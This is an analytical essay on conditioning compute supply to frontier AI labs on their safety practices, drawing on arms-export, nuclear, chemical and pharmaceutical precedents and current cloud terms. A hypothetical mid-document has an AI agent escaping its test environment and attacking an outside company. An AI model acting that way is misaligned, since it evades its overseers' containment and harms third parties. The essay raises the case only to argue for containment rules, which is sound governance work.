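# Conditioning compute supply on frontier AI labs' safety practices

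## How frontier labs obtain compute, and what a condition of supply is

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly from specialised AI chips, used to train and run AI models. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, need more of it than most can finance alone, so they get much of it from a few other firms, called compute suppliers. Some suppliers sell chips, and Nvidia is the best known of these. Others are cloud providers, which rent out time on chips in data centres they own.

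States that export arms and nuclear reactors have long attached conditions to their sales. A compute supplier could in principle do the same, supplying a frontier lab only if the lab commits to managing its models' risks in certain ways. The form such a condition could take depends a good deal on what the supplier and lab exchange.

### Buying, renting and leasing

In *Jensen Huang*, an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel outlined how Nvidia systems are made. Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. TSMC makes the processors and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and another firm in Taiwan assembles the racks. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium. Someone then has to install the racks in a building with enough electricity and keep them running. Buying, renting and leasing differ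 in who owns the chips and who does that work.

A lab that buys chips owns them and either runs them itself or hires someone to. Huang told Patel that any operator can buy Nvidia's systems, and that Nvidia helped xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to operate its own. Buying is the expensive option. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have the money and credit history to buy chips and build data centres, while younger companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others. The younger companies do buy some hardware, and Anthropic has a supply agreement with the chip designer AMD that could exceed $20 billion. A chip supplier loses most of its control once it delivers the chips. It can refuse the next order, or stop providing repairs and software support, but the chips it has already delivered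 keep working.

Renting is what most people mean by "the cloud". The provider keeps the chips and the building, and its staff run them while the lab works on the machines remotely. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that labs often choose this because an advanced model needs a data centre with tens of thousands of AI chips, the upfront cost is very large, and a provider that builds for many customers gets economies of scale. The contracts are long. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the deals in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. By November the minimums were $121.3 billion for Google and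 $47.2 billion for Microsoft, both running to 2033, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*.

A cloud provider keeps serving its customer throughout that time. It can see some of what the customer does and is technically able to cut off access at any moment, but its legal right to do so depends on the contract.

Leasing falls between the two. The lab leases chips for several years for its own exclusive use, and other companies house and run them. Anthropic calls its version Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside partners secure the land, power and facilities and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. Tom's Hardware, quoting the prospectus, puts the rent on five-year leases of Broadcom equipment at about $161.2 billion before interest.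 Forlini gives $125.2 billion for the Direct leases, and it is unclear whether the two figures cover the same contracts. Both are far larger than the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

Leasing makes it harder to say who the supplier is. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* summarises an October 2026 deal in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. The new company will own the chips, and another firm may run the building that houses them. A safety clause in one firm's contract would not oblige the others to act on it. Broadcom also has a financial stake in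 Anthropic's continued payments, because it has agreed to cover part of the shortfall, up to about $43 billion, if Anthropic defaults on the lease.

### The suppliers in late 2026

Nvidia sells to nearly everyone. Huang told Patel that its systems are in every cloud, including those of Google and Amazon, which make competing chips. AMD is the main alternative among firms that sell chips on the open market. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* names Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as customers running work on AMD's newest racks. Broadcom develops the TPU with Google.

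The large cloud providers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Smaller, younger companies, including CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale and TensorWave, do little except rent out AI chips. TensorWave, though small by comparison, has signed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). A German stock-market site put OpenAI's promises to its suppliers at more than $730 billion in *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026): about $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $138 billion to Amazon, and some $20 billion each to CoreWeave and the chip designer Cerebras. Many of these amounts are ceilings, so the suppliers may never receive all of the money.

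Several suppliers compete with the labs they supply. Google builds the Gemini models and sells compute to Anthropic. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI and the maker of the Grok models, has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of capacity on Nvidia chips into 2029. Amazon and Microsoft also have AI products, and Anthropic warns investors that all three big clouds could put their own compute needs ahead of Anthropic's, or learn things from its usage that help them compete. Oracle, CoreWeave and the other specialist companies that rent out compute don't have frontier models of their own.

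Some suppliers also own stakes in the labs. When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, Amazon held roughly 9% of the company and Google at least 6.6%, according to Bloomberg's calculations in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Amazon also holds loans that it could convert into another 11%, although an agreement caps its stake at 12% unless Amazon waives the cap. Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026) reports that seven suppliers then committed a further $26 billion alongside the share offering, with $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia and smaller sums from AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC. Nvidia also has a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Conversely, OpenAI lent the chip designer Cerebras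 $1 billion and holds options on its shares.

These stakes are large but do not amount to control. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, attributes this to the attention that control would attract. The seven suppliers' new Anthropic shares carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class of shares as "primarily strategic business partners". Since a supplier cannot use these shares to vote on how the lab handles safety, the supply contract is the obvious place to get a formal say.

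### What a lab's safety practices consist of

A lab's safety practices are the things it does to keep its models from causing severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into critical computer systems, or acting outside human control. Staff and sometimes outside testers run capability tests, which measure whether a model can do dangerous things. Where it can, the lab adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, watching for suspicious accounts, or limiting access to vetted customers. It also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, because a thief could run a copy with the safeguards removed. And it needs rules, set in advance, for what findings will make it stop training a model or hold back a release. Most frontier labs publish some version of these practices in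 a frontier safety policy, a document that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

Rules for halting are the hardest to define. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, its chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This is a serious public commitment, but it doesn't include a test result that would stop either. A few weeks earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi had the impression from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. A supplier could hold a lab to a halting rule only if the lab had one that an outsider could recognise.

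### Four questions about any condition

A condition of supply is a term that a buyer must meet to get goods or keep getting them. Conditions vary widely, but four questions are enough to classify them.

A condition of supply may concern the buyer's identity (who owns the company, where it is based, and whether it is under sanctions). It may concern what anyone does with the chips. Or it may concern the buyer's safety practice, meaning how the buyer does its own work.

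A supplier can settle some conditions of supply once, before the sale, but others only make sense as duties that last as long as the supply does. A one-time check becomes less informative over a long contract. If Amazon had checked Anthropic's testing programme only when their current deal began in May 2026, it would have learned very little about the models Anthropic will be training on Amazon's machines in 2035.

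Conditions of supply differ in who checks that the buyer complies. Sometimes nobody does, and the supplier relies on the buyer's signed commitment. Otherwise the supplier, an independent evaluator or a government agency may check, and they can see quite different things. Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud provider can probably use its billing and technical data to tell whether a customer is training a very large model and how much compute the job has used. It cannot tell whether the lab ran a particular safety test unless it has access to the lab's code and data.

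After a breach, the supplier might give the buyer time to fix the problem, hold back the next delivery, suspend service or end the contract. Much depends on the contract's termination terms. After initial periods that end in early 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can cancel their deal on 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI could end it over safety without proving a breach. A provider that has given up the right to cancel on notice would need a safety clause that specifies a remedy.

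To see how the answers combine, suppose a cloud provider called Northfield rents a cluster of 50,000 chips to a lab called Calder for five years, under a contract with these three clauses.

| Clause | What it is about | When it applies | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder must disclose its owners, and none may be under sanctions | Buyer's identity | Before signing | Northfield's compliance staff | Northfield does not sign |
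| Nobody may run cyberattacks from the cluster | Use of the goods | Throughout | Northfield, from network traffic and outside complaints | Northfield suspends the accounts involved |
| Before Calder deploys a model that it trained on the cluster, it must test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks | Buyer's safety practice | Throughout, at each deployment | An evaluator whom both sides accept | Northfield withholds further chips until Calder runs the test |

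The last two clauses both concern cyberattacks, but a lab can breach either one without breaching the other. Suppose Calder releases a model without testing it, and a criminal runs that model on another company's machines to break into a hospital. Calder has kept to the ban on attacks, because no attack came from Northfield's cluster. It broke the testing clause when it released the model, and would have done so even if nobody had misused it. Now suppose Calder tests everything diligently, but one of its engineers uses the cluster to attack a rival. That breaches the ban but not the testing clause.

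The ban on attacks is a use condition, which limits what anyone may do with the rented machines. The duty to test is a practice condition, which governs how the lab runs its own safety work. A practice condition can be worded as a limit on use. For example, Northfield's lawyers might write that Calder "shall not use the cluster" to train any model that it will deploy untested. A condition is about use if the lab can comply just by keeping certain activities off the machines. This one is about practice because Calder has to carry out a test.

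One reason to want practice conditions is that they might prevent harm nobody intended. Suppose Calder is testing an AI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, and the agent gets out of its test environment and attacks an outside company from Northfield's cluster. Calder has breached the use condition, though nobody at Calder meant to attack anyone. Northfield can suspend the account, but by then the attack has happened. A practice condition, such as a rule about how Calder contains its agents during tests, might have prevented it.

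Cloud providers already write use conditions into their standard terms. The proposal to make compute depend on a lab's safety goes further by adding practice conditions, which give the supplier a say in how its customer works. Here, a safety condition means a practice condition on how a lab manages the risk of severe harm from its models.

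## Conditions attached to arms, reactors and dangerous chemicals

Arms exports are the obvious precedent for attaching conditions to compute. The conditions on arms are old and detailed, they bind the buyer, and much of the paperwork is public. But states impose nearly all of them, and nearly all restrict use or onward transfer. Reactor vendors and chemical makers have come closer to imposing a safety condition, though with much less force.

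### The American end-use certificate

An end-use undertaking is a buyer's signed promise about who will use the goods and for what. The American version is Form DSP-83, the Nontransfer and Use Certificate. A company needs a State Department licence to export "significant military equipment", meaning items that US law controls more tightly because of their military usefulness. Under the regulation, as reprinted by FindLaw, the department won't issue the licence until it has the completed form.

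The U.S. Department of State's *Instructions for DSP-83* (2005) explain which parts of the form each party fills in. The form lists the goods with their quantities, model numbers and values, and for spare parts it names the machine they will go into. It also names the end-user, which cannot be a bank or a freight agent, and is signed by up to four parties.

A foreign company that buys the goods to deliver to somebody else signs as the consignee. It certifies that it will not re-export, resell or otherwise dispose of them outside the named country without the State Department's written approval. It also promises not to hand them to anyone, including the end-user, if there is reason to believe they will end up somewhere other than the destination on the form. It must promptly report any change in the facts or its intentions.

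The end-user makes a similar but slightly stricter promise not to pass the goods to any other person, even inside its own country.

When the State Department asks, an official of the buyer's government signs a promise not to authorise a re-export without written American approval. If the goods are for its armed forces, the government also promises to use them only for the purposes in its mutual defence assistance agreement with the United States. If it has no such agreement, the purposes in a shared defence treaty apply. If there is no treaty either, the forces may use the goods only for internal security, individual self-defence or civic action.

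Last, the American exporter certifies that it did not alter the form after the others signed.

This is routine. The U.S. Department of State's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* estimates 2,947 forms a year at about an hour each, and the forms still require ink signatures.

The exporter's part in all this is mostly clerical. It sends the form abroad, collects the signatures and passes them on, but only the State Department can approve an exception. The company that made the weapon cannot. Nor does the form have anything on how the buyer trains its soldiers or stores its ammunition, and it gives nobody a right to inspect. (How well governments check such promises afterwards comes up later, with verification.)

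A compute supplier could copy the DSP-83 almost line by line. Calder, the imaginary lab from the previous section, would name itself as the sole user of Northfield's cluster, describe the work, and promise not to sublet any capacity without Northfield's approval. Northfield would then have a written promise about who was using its machines, but Calder would still be free to release a model it had never tested.

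### Consent to re-transfer

The DSP-83 covers sales by companies. When the US government sells or leases weapons to another state, the rules are in section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act (*Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*). Before any sale, the buying state must agree not to transfer the equipment to anyone outside its own officers, employees and agents, or use it for a purpose other than the one for which the United States supplied it, unless the President consents. It must also give the equipment "substantially the same degree of security protection" that the US government would.

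The security duty stands out as a practice condition because it requires the buyer to guard the equipment to an American standard. It covers only one practice, and it is meant to prevent theft or leakage rather than accidents. But a lab's duty to protect its model weights is closely similar, and the security duty is the best starting point for a supplier looking for an arms-trade precedent for a practice condition.

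The President may not consent to a transfer to a country to which the United States would not itself transfer the item. For significant items, either the current owner must first demilitarise them or the new recipient must promise in writing not to pass them on without the President's consent, which extends the condition to the new recipient. Congress gets notice of large transfers, generally those worth $14 million or more for major defence equipment and $50 million or more for anything else, and then has 30 days to block the transfer by joint resolution. The thresholds are higher and the wait shorter for NATO members and a few other allies, and the President can skip the wait by certifying an emergency. Some less sensitive American components built into another country's weapons can go to allied governments without prior consent, as long as the US government is notified within 30 days.

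The penalties require a "substantial" violation, judged by the quantity of equipment or the gravity of the consequences, and either a finding by the President or a joint resolution of Congress. A state that misuses American weapons, passes them on without consent or fails to secure them can lose American credits and loan guarantees. The harsher penalty, an end to cash sales and to deliveries already contracted for, applies under section 3 only to use for an unauthorised purpose. If the President made the finding, he can let cash sales continue by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm American security. A state that has lost its eligibility regains it once the President determines that the violation has ceased and accepts the state's assurances that it won't recur.

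So the supplier decides whether to enforce, and the law was written on the expectation that enforcement will sometimes hurt the supplier too. A cloud provider that owns part of its customer and relies on a decade of payments from it would face the same choice, with no equivalent of Congress to overrule its decision.

### Switzerland and the Gepard shells

Most refusals of consent happen in private, but one public refusal concerned shells for the Gepard, a German anti-aircraft tank. According to Euronews (2022), Swiss companies supplied the shells to the German army decades ago on the condition that it not re-export them.

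When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Article 18 of the *Federal Act of 13 December 1996 on War Material* (1996) generally allowed Switzerland to license exports of war material only to a foreign government, or to a company acting for one, and only if that government declared that it would not re-export the goods. The *Ordinance of 25 February 1998 on War Material* (1998) required the buying country to promise not to export, sell, lend or give the goods to anyone abroad without the consent of the Swiss licensing authority. Where the risk of diversion was high, the authority could reserve the right to carry out on-site checks.

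In April 2022 Switzerland turned down two German inquiries about sending Swiss ammunition to Ukraine, one for the Gepard's 35mm shells and one for 12.7mm rounds (Euronews, 2022). It refused two further requests in June, according to *Ukraine* (2022), a statement from SECO, the Swiss economic affairs secretariat. Germany wanted to send about 12,400 rounds of 35mm ammunition, and Denmark 22 Swiss-made armoured personnel carriers. Germany's defence minister, Christine Lambrecht, wrote again about the shells in October and was refused again on 3 November.

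The Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research's *No approval for the transfer of Swiss war materiel to Ukraine* (2022) gives two reasons for the refusal. The law of neutrality requires Switzerland to treat both sides of a war equally, and the War Materiel Act bars supplying any country in an international armed conflict. On that reading, the government had no discretion, even though the shells were for air defence and the request came from a friendly democracy.

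Germany could physically have shipped the shells without permission, but it repeatedly asked. This suggests that a promise can bind without inspections when the buyer is a state that cares about keeping its word and expects to keep trading.

The Swiss refusal delayed ammunition for Ukraine when it badly needed air defence, and it gave Germany a reason to stop depending on Swiss supply. Germany paid for new shells, and the arms company Rheinmetall set up a production line for them at Unterlüss, in Germany. Rheinmetall's *Made in Germany* (2023) announced the first shipment in September 2023, ten months after the last refusal. The order was for 300,000 rounds, compared with the 12,400 that Switzerland had withheld.

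Switzerland also refused requests from Spain and the Netherlands, and Swissinfo describes concern that European states had grown wary of buying arms that came with restrictions. *Avrupa'da dengeleri değiştirecek karar*, an article in the Turkish daily Sözcü, reports that Germany shut Swiss firms out of some tenders and that Denmark and the Netherlands suspended orders. The total damage is harder to see, since the same article, citing AFP, puts Swiss arms exports in 2025 at 948.2 million francs, up 43% on the year, with Germany as the largest buyer.

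The Swiss parliament loosened the rule anyway. Under the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026), the government generally no longer needs a declaration, but may demand one where foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it. On 29 November 2026 voters approved the change with 54.3% in favour, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). The revised Act favours 36 partner states. Direct deliveries to Ukraine remain illegal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026). Sözcü reports that existing undertakings stay binding, which presumably includes Germany's promise about the old shells.

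The June 2022 decision also covered parts, which are a closer parallel to compute than the shells are. Switzerland refused to let finished weapons go to Ukraine, but it allowed its companies to keep exporting parts to weapons makers in Germany and Italy, even if the weapons built with them might then go to Ukraine. Its practice was to approve such exports when the Swiss parts made up less than half of the end product's value. Swiss control therefore ended once the parts were built into someone else's product. Compute is always an input to another product, and a ban on re-transferring chips would not stop a lab from copying the model it trained on them and sending it anywhere.

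### Reactors: what governments require

Sellers of nuclear reactors face two sets of conditions, one from governments and one that they wrote for themselves.

An American company can export a reactor only to a country that has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act lists nine terms that such an agreement must normally contain. The partner must guarantee not to use what it receives for any nuclear explosive device or other military purpose. It must physically protect the material, and it may not pass it on, enrich it or reprocess it without American consent. A partner that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state must also accept "safeguards", which are accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all its nuclear activities. If the partner tests a bomb or breaks off its safeguards agreement, the United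 States can demand the goods back.

Safeguards exist to catch a state that diverts uranium or plutonium to weapons. None of the nine terms concerns whether the partner can run a reactor without an accident. The agreements usually name reactor safety as a subject for cooperation, but they don't require the partner to pass a safety test.

Congress adopted most of the present terms in 1978, after a bad experience with looser ones. India had built a research reactor with Canadian help and American heavy water, and had given assurances that it would use them for peaceful purposes. In 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. This is why the current law refers to *any* explosive device. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept the reactor and went on to build more of its own. A lab that promised a compute supplier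 to develop models "responsibly" would have about as much room to interpret its promise as India had.

The terms did hold when the buyer wanted the reactors more than the technology it was giving up. The United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States in 2009 not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its own soil, and it has since built four large reactors without doing either.

### Reactors: what vendors required of themselves

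The *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015), a revision of a 2011 code, go beyond the government agreements. The vendors who adopted them pledged to look at the customer country's safety arrangements before signing a contract.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, convened the vendors in 2008 and ran the talks. Nine companies from Canada, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States adopted the resulting code in 2011 (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2011). No Chinese company joined, although China was then supplying reactors to Pakistan, so World Nuclear News' *Reactor vendors sign up to code* isn't quite right to describe the nine as all the exporters of the day.

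The procedure starts before the contract. The vendor expects the customer state to have joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, or to have said that it will before the plant starts up. The vendor must also have made "a reasonable judgment" on several other matters:

- whether the state has the laws, regulator and organisations that a safe nuclear programme needs, either in place or under development along IAEA lines;
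- whether it has the industry to support safe operation over the long term, or a credible plan to build it;
- whether it took severe accidents into account when choosing the site;
- whether it has, or will have in good time, rules for physical security and a plan for spent fuel and waste;
- whether a scheme to compensate accident victims will be in force before the fuel arrives.

The vendor doesn't have to investigate all this from scratch. The customer state supplies the information on safety arrangements, which can come from a self-assessment or from an outside review, such as one under IAEA auspices.

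The contract should then assign responsibility for particular tasks, including a safety analysis at least as rigorous as the vendor's home country would expect, a strong safety culture on the building site, training for the customer's staff, and written emergency procedures. After the plant opens, the operator has the prime responsibility. The vendor helps to identify improvements but carries them out only when the operator requests them and the two agree on terms.

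This is a close model for compute in substance, because private companies committed to asking about the buyer's ability to handle something dangerous. The vendors also relied on standards that an expert public body had already written, so they did not have to work out for each sale what reactor safety requires.

The Principles also have weaknesses. They are, by their own terms, voluntary and without legal effect. Before signing, the vendor assesses the customer state but gives much less scrutiny to the company that will run the plant. The phrase "under development" lets a country qualify when it has barely started. Most of the assessment happens once, at the start, for a plant that may run for 60 years. A vendor that learns of a serious non-proliferation concern must consult its own government and follow its instructions, but no similar rule covers safety. If the customer's regulator collapsed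 ten years in, the Principles would not call for the vendor to stop supplying parts.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* lists twelve adopting vendors and describes periodic meetings to review implementation, but it names no sale that a vendor turned down, so the Principles' effect is hard to establish. Carnegie suspended the project in 2016. The Principles may have shaped how vendors talked to new customers, and a vendor that declined a sale would have had little reason to announce it. But with no published results and no convenor, the Principles are weak evidence that safety conditions set by suppliers work, though they are better evidence that competitors can agree on what those conditions should be.

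### Chemical makers and the customer's tank farm

Chemical companies use the term "product stewardship" for looking after a product once it leaves the factory. It became an industry programme after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Canadian producers started a scheme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. The association added a product stewardship code for its members in the early 1990s.

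That code's rules on customers set out escalating steps. A member company first gives the customer information on the product's hazards, in proportion to the risk. If it learns that the customer is handling the product improperly, it works with the customer to correct this. If the company decides for itself that the handling is not improving, it takes further measures, the last of which is to stop selling.

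Suppose a company delivers chlorine by rail to a small water-treatment firm, and its driver sees that the unloading hoses are cracked and the staff have no breathing equipment. Under the code, the company would send someone to train the staff and perhaps hold the next delivery until the hoses were replaced. The customer has broken no law about what it may use chlorine for. The company is setting a practice condition, like requiring a lab to test its models.

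Three things make this easier for a chemical maker than for suppliers in most trades. The company usually knows more about the hazard than the customer does. It delivers repeatedly, so it keeps seeing the site and always has a next shipment to withhold. It also has a selfish motive, since an accident with its product can bring lawsuits and stricter regulation. A cloud provider shares the second advantage but may not have the first, as a later section discusses.

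How often companies drop a customer over safety is not publicly known. They rarely announce it, and the customer has even less reason to. In a 2000 study of Responsible Care, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared toxic emissions from American chemical plants and found that members of the scheme were improving more slowly than non-members. They attributed this to the lack of sanctions, which let poor performers join for the reputation. The study covered members' own plants and did not directly measure how they dealt with customers, but it seems unlikely that companies that were lax at their own plants policed their buyers strictly. The association later required members to undergo outside audits.

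### Drug makers and executions

Drug makers provide the clearest case of private sellers enforcing a condition against determined buyers. American states that execute prisoners by lethal injection need drugs that hospitals also use, and from about 2011 the makers tried to stop the states from getting them.

Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, planned to produce it in Italy. The Italian authorities wanted an assurance that none would be used in executions. Hospira could not give one and left the market in January 2011, which also deprived hospitals of the drug. Several states switched to pentobarbital, made by the Danish company Lundbeck. In July 2011, Lundbeck began routing all orders through a single specialist distributor, which would turn away prisons in states that carried out lethal injections. Other buyers had to sign a form stating that the drug was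 for their own use, that they would not redistribute it without Lundbeck's written permission, and that they would not make it available for capital punishment.

That company-written form combines an end-use undertaking with a re-transfer rule. Pfizer followed in 2016 with similar restrictions on seven drugs. It sold them only to selected wholesalers and direct buyers, on condition that they not resell to prisons for lethal injections. It also required government buyers to certify that the drugs were for patient care and said it would monitor distribution.

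The controls led states to postpone executions, change their drug combinations and pass laws to hide their suppliers' names, but they did not stop executions. Texas bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and had made no promise to Lundbeck or Pfizer. The federal government found its own supply and executed 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024.

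Arkansas ignored the condition. The distributor McKesson complained in 2017 that the state had bought one of Pfizer's restricted drugs by letting the company believe the purchase was for medical use. McKesson refunded the money and asked for the drug back, but Arkansas kept it. A judge barred the state from using it, the state's supreme court lifted the order, and Arkansas executed four men that April. Once the state had the drug, the contract did little to control its use. A chip supplier would be in much the same position after delivery.

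### Which precedents fit a lab

The table pairs each instrument with a clause that a compute supplier could write. The first two are the best tested and have governments behind them, but they restrict use and onward transfer. Drug makers have written such terms into contracts on their own, but those also concern use. The closest precedents for a seller setting terms on how its customer manages danger are the reactor vendors' code and the chemical makers' stewardship. Stewardship is the closer of the two because the chemical maker examines the customer itself and continues to do so after the first delivery, but it also has the least public evidence of enforcement. A supplier that wanted a binding safety condition would therefore have to base its content on chemical stewardship and add the signed undertakings and stated penalties used in the arms trade.

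| Instrument | Who demands it | What the buyer takes on | Possible compute clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use undertaking (DSP-83) | A state, through the exporter | To be the real end-user and not to pass the goods on without approval | Calder names everyone who will use the cluster and reports any change |
| Re-transfer consent (Arms Export Control Act, section 3) | A state | To get consent before any transfer or new use | Calder may not resell or sublet capacity without Northfield's consent |
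| Security duty (same section) | A state | To guard the equipment as well as the supplying state would | Calder protects its model weights to a standard named in the contract |
| Nuclear cooperation agreement | A state, with IAEA inspectors checking | No explosive or military use, inspection, and return of the goods after a serious breach | Calder admits an independent evaluator, and Northfield may reclaim the capacity after a serious breach |
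| *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* | Vendors, voluntarily | To show, before the contract, that safety rules and institutions exist or are on the way | Before signing, Calder shows a frontier safety policy and an outside review of it |
| Product stewardship | A company | To handle the product safely, and to improve when the supplier finds fault | Calder tests each model before deployment; if it fails to, Northfield first helps, then holds back further chips, then ends supply |
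| Execution-drug contracts | A company | Not to use the drug for executions or resell it for them | Calder does not use the cluster, or let anyone else use it, for a named purpose such as cyberattacks |

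## What compute suppliers require now, and what they have said

Compute suppliers mostly restrict what buyers do with their products, as arms exporters and drug makers did. Suppliers' standard terms prohibit certain uses of the machines but barely restrict how a frontier lab handles its own models. During 2026, though, the heads of SpaceX and Nvidia each said they would cut off an AI company whose work became dangerous. Both statements go well beyond the two companies' known written terms.

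### The cloud providers' standard terms

A cloud provider sets out many of its rules in an acceptable use policy, a standard list of things customers may not do with its service. The large providers' lists are short and similar, though they are revised from time to time. In 2025, Amazon Web Services banned illegal and fraudulent activity, child abuse material, the encouragement of violence or terrorism, spam, and attacks on other people's computers and networks. Microsoft and Google had similar lists for their clouds. CoreWeave's policy was also a general list, although the company rents mostly to AI companies. Oracle's was the broadest, since it also barred customers from using its services to cause damage or injury to any person or property.

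All of these conditions govern how customers use the compute. A lab whose agent escaped from a test, as Calder's did, would be in breach once the agent attacked someone, but not for setting up the test carelessly.

Some clauses that sound like AI safety rules are mainly about outages. Google barred customers from "high risk activities", defined as those where the use or failure of its services could be expected to lead to death, injury or environmental damage. Its examples included nuclear facilities, air traffic control and weaponry. Microsoft had a similar rule for applications in which a failure of its service could kill or seriously injure someone. If a hospital runs its ventilators from the cloud, an outage endangers patients, and the provider doesn't want to be liable. But if a lab is training a dangerous model, an outage would, if anything, reduce the danger. Google's wording covers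 "use" as well as failure, so a lawyer could try to apply it to a lab whose model helped somebody build a weapon, but it would be an awkward fit.

Providers have sometimes read more into a use condition than its wording contains. In January 2021, days after a mob stormed the US Capitol, AWS stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters. AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, which its policy banned, but it objected to how Parler handled them, saying it could not serve a customer that was unable to identify and remove such posts effectively. AWS was in effect demanding a working moderation system, which is a practice condition. It gave Parler about a day's notice, and Parler came back online with other hosts about a month later.

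A cloud provider could reason the same way about a lab whose agents kept escaping from their test environments. But Parler was a small customer, and AWS lost little by dropping it. Microsoft also lost little when it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit in 2025. No cloud provider is known to have cut off a frontier lab on such grounds.

Cloud providers do set written conditions on customers' practices, but they attach them to their ready-made AI services. In 2025, AWS had a separate policy for these services. It required customers who used them for "consequential decisions", such as medical diagnoses or hiring, to assess the risks and put in place human oversight and testing. AWS could also ask customers how they intended to use the services. Microsoft required companies that built applications on the AI models it hosted to test those applications thoroughly, control their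 inputs and outputs, and give users a way to report problems.

These duties resemble the testing clause in Calder's imaginary contract with Northfield, but they were written for companies that use somebody else's model to build products such as a bank's chatbot. A lab that rents bare machines to train its own model is bound only by the general list, so the customers doing the riskiest work have the lightest duties. This is probably because a provider expects to share the blame for what its own AI service produces, but sees itself more as a landlord when it rents out machines.

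The standard terms also let the provider end or suspend service easily. In 2025 AWS could end its ordinary customer agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, and Google could suspend a customer that did not correct a policy breach within 24 hours of being asked. Frontier labs negotiate their own contracts, which can be much harder to end. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports, citing Data Center Dynamics, that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, except after a serious, uncorrected breach. Under such a contract, a lab's failure to run a safety test would give the supplier grounds to cancel only if the contract required the test.

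### The safety board that Microsoft bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI once had an arrangement that came closer to a safety condition, because it gave Microsoft a formal say in which models OpenAI released. In 2023, when Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud provider, OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability level, such as GPT-4.

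OpenAI had the same say over Microsoft. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board did nothing to stop the wider release after it found out. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then acknowledged it.

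A supplier can agree with a lab on a rule about releases and then be in more of a hurry than the lab. Microsoft, for example, wanted GPT-4 in its own products. A supplier with no product built on the lab's models would have had less reason to skip the approval, though it would probably not have had a seat on the board either.

### Nvidia's licences and its buyer list

Nvidia sells most of its chips through server makers and distributors, so the company that runs them often has no sales contract with Nvidia. Nvidia's software licence covers more companies than its sales contracts do, because the chips need Nvidia's software and whoever installs it must accept the terms.

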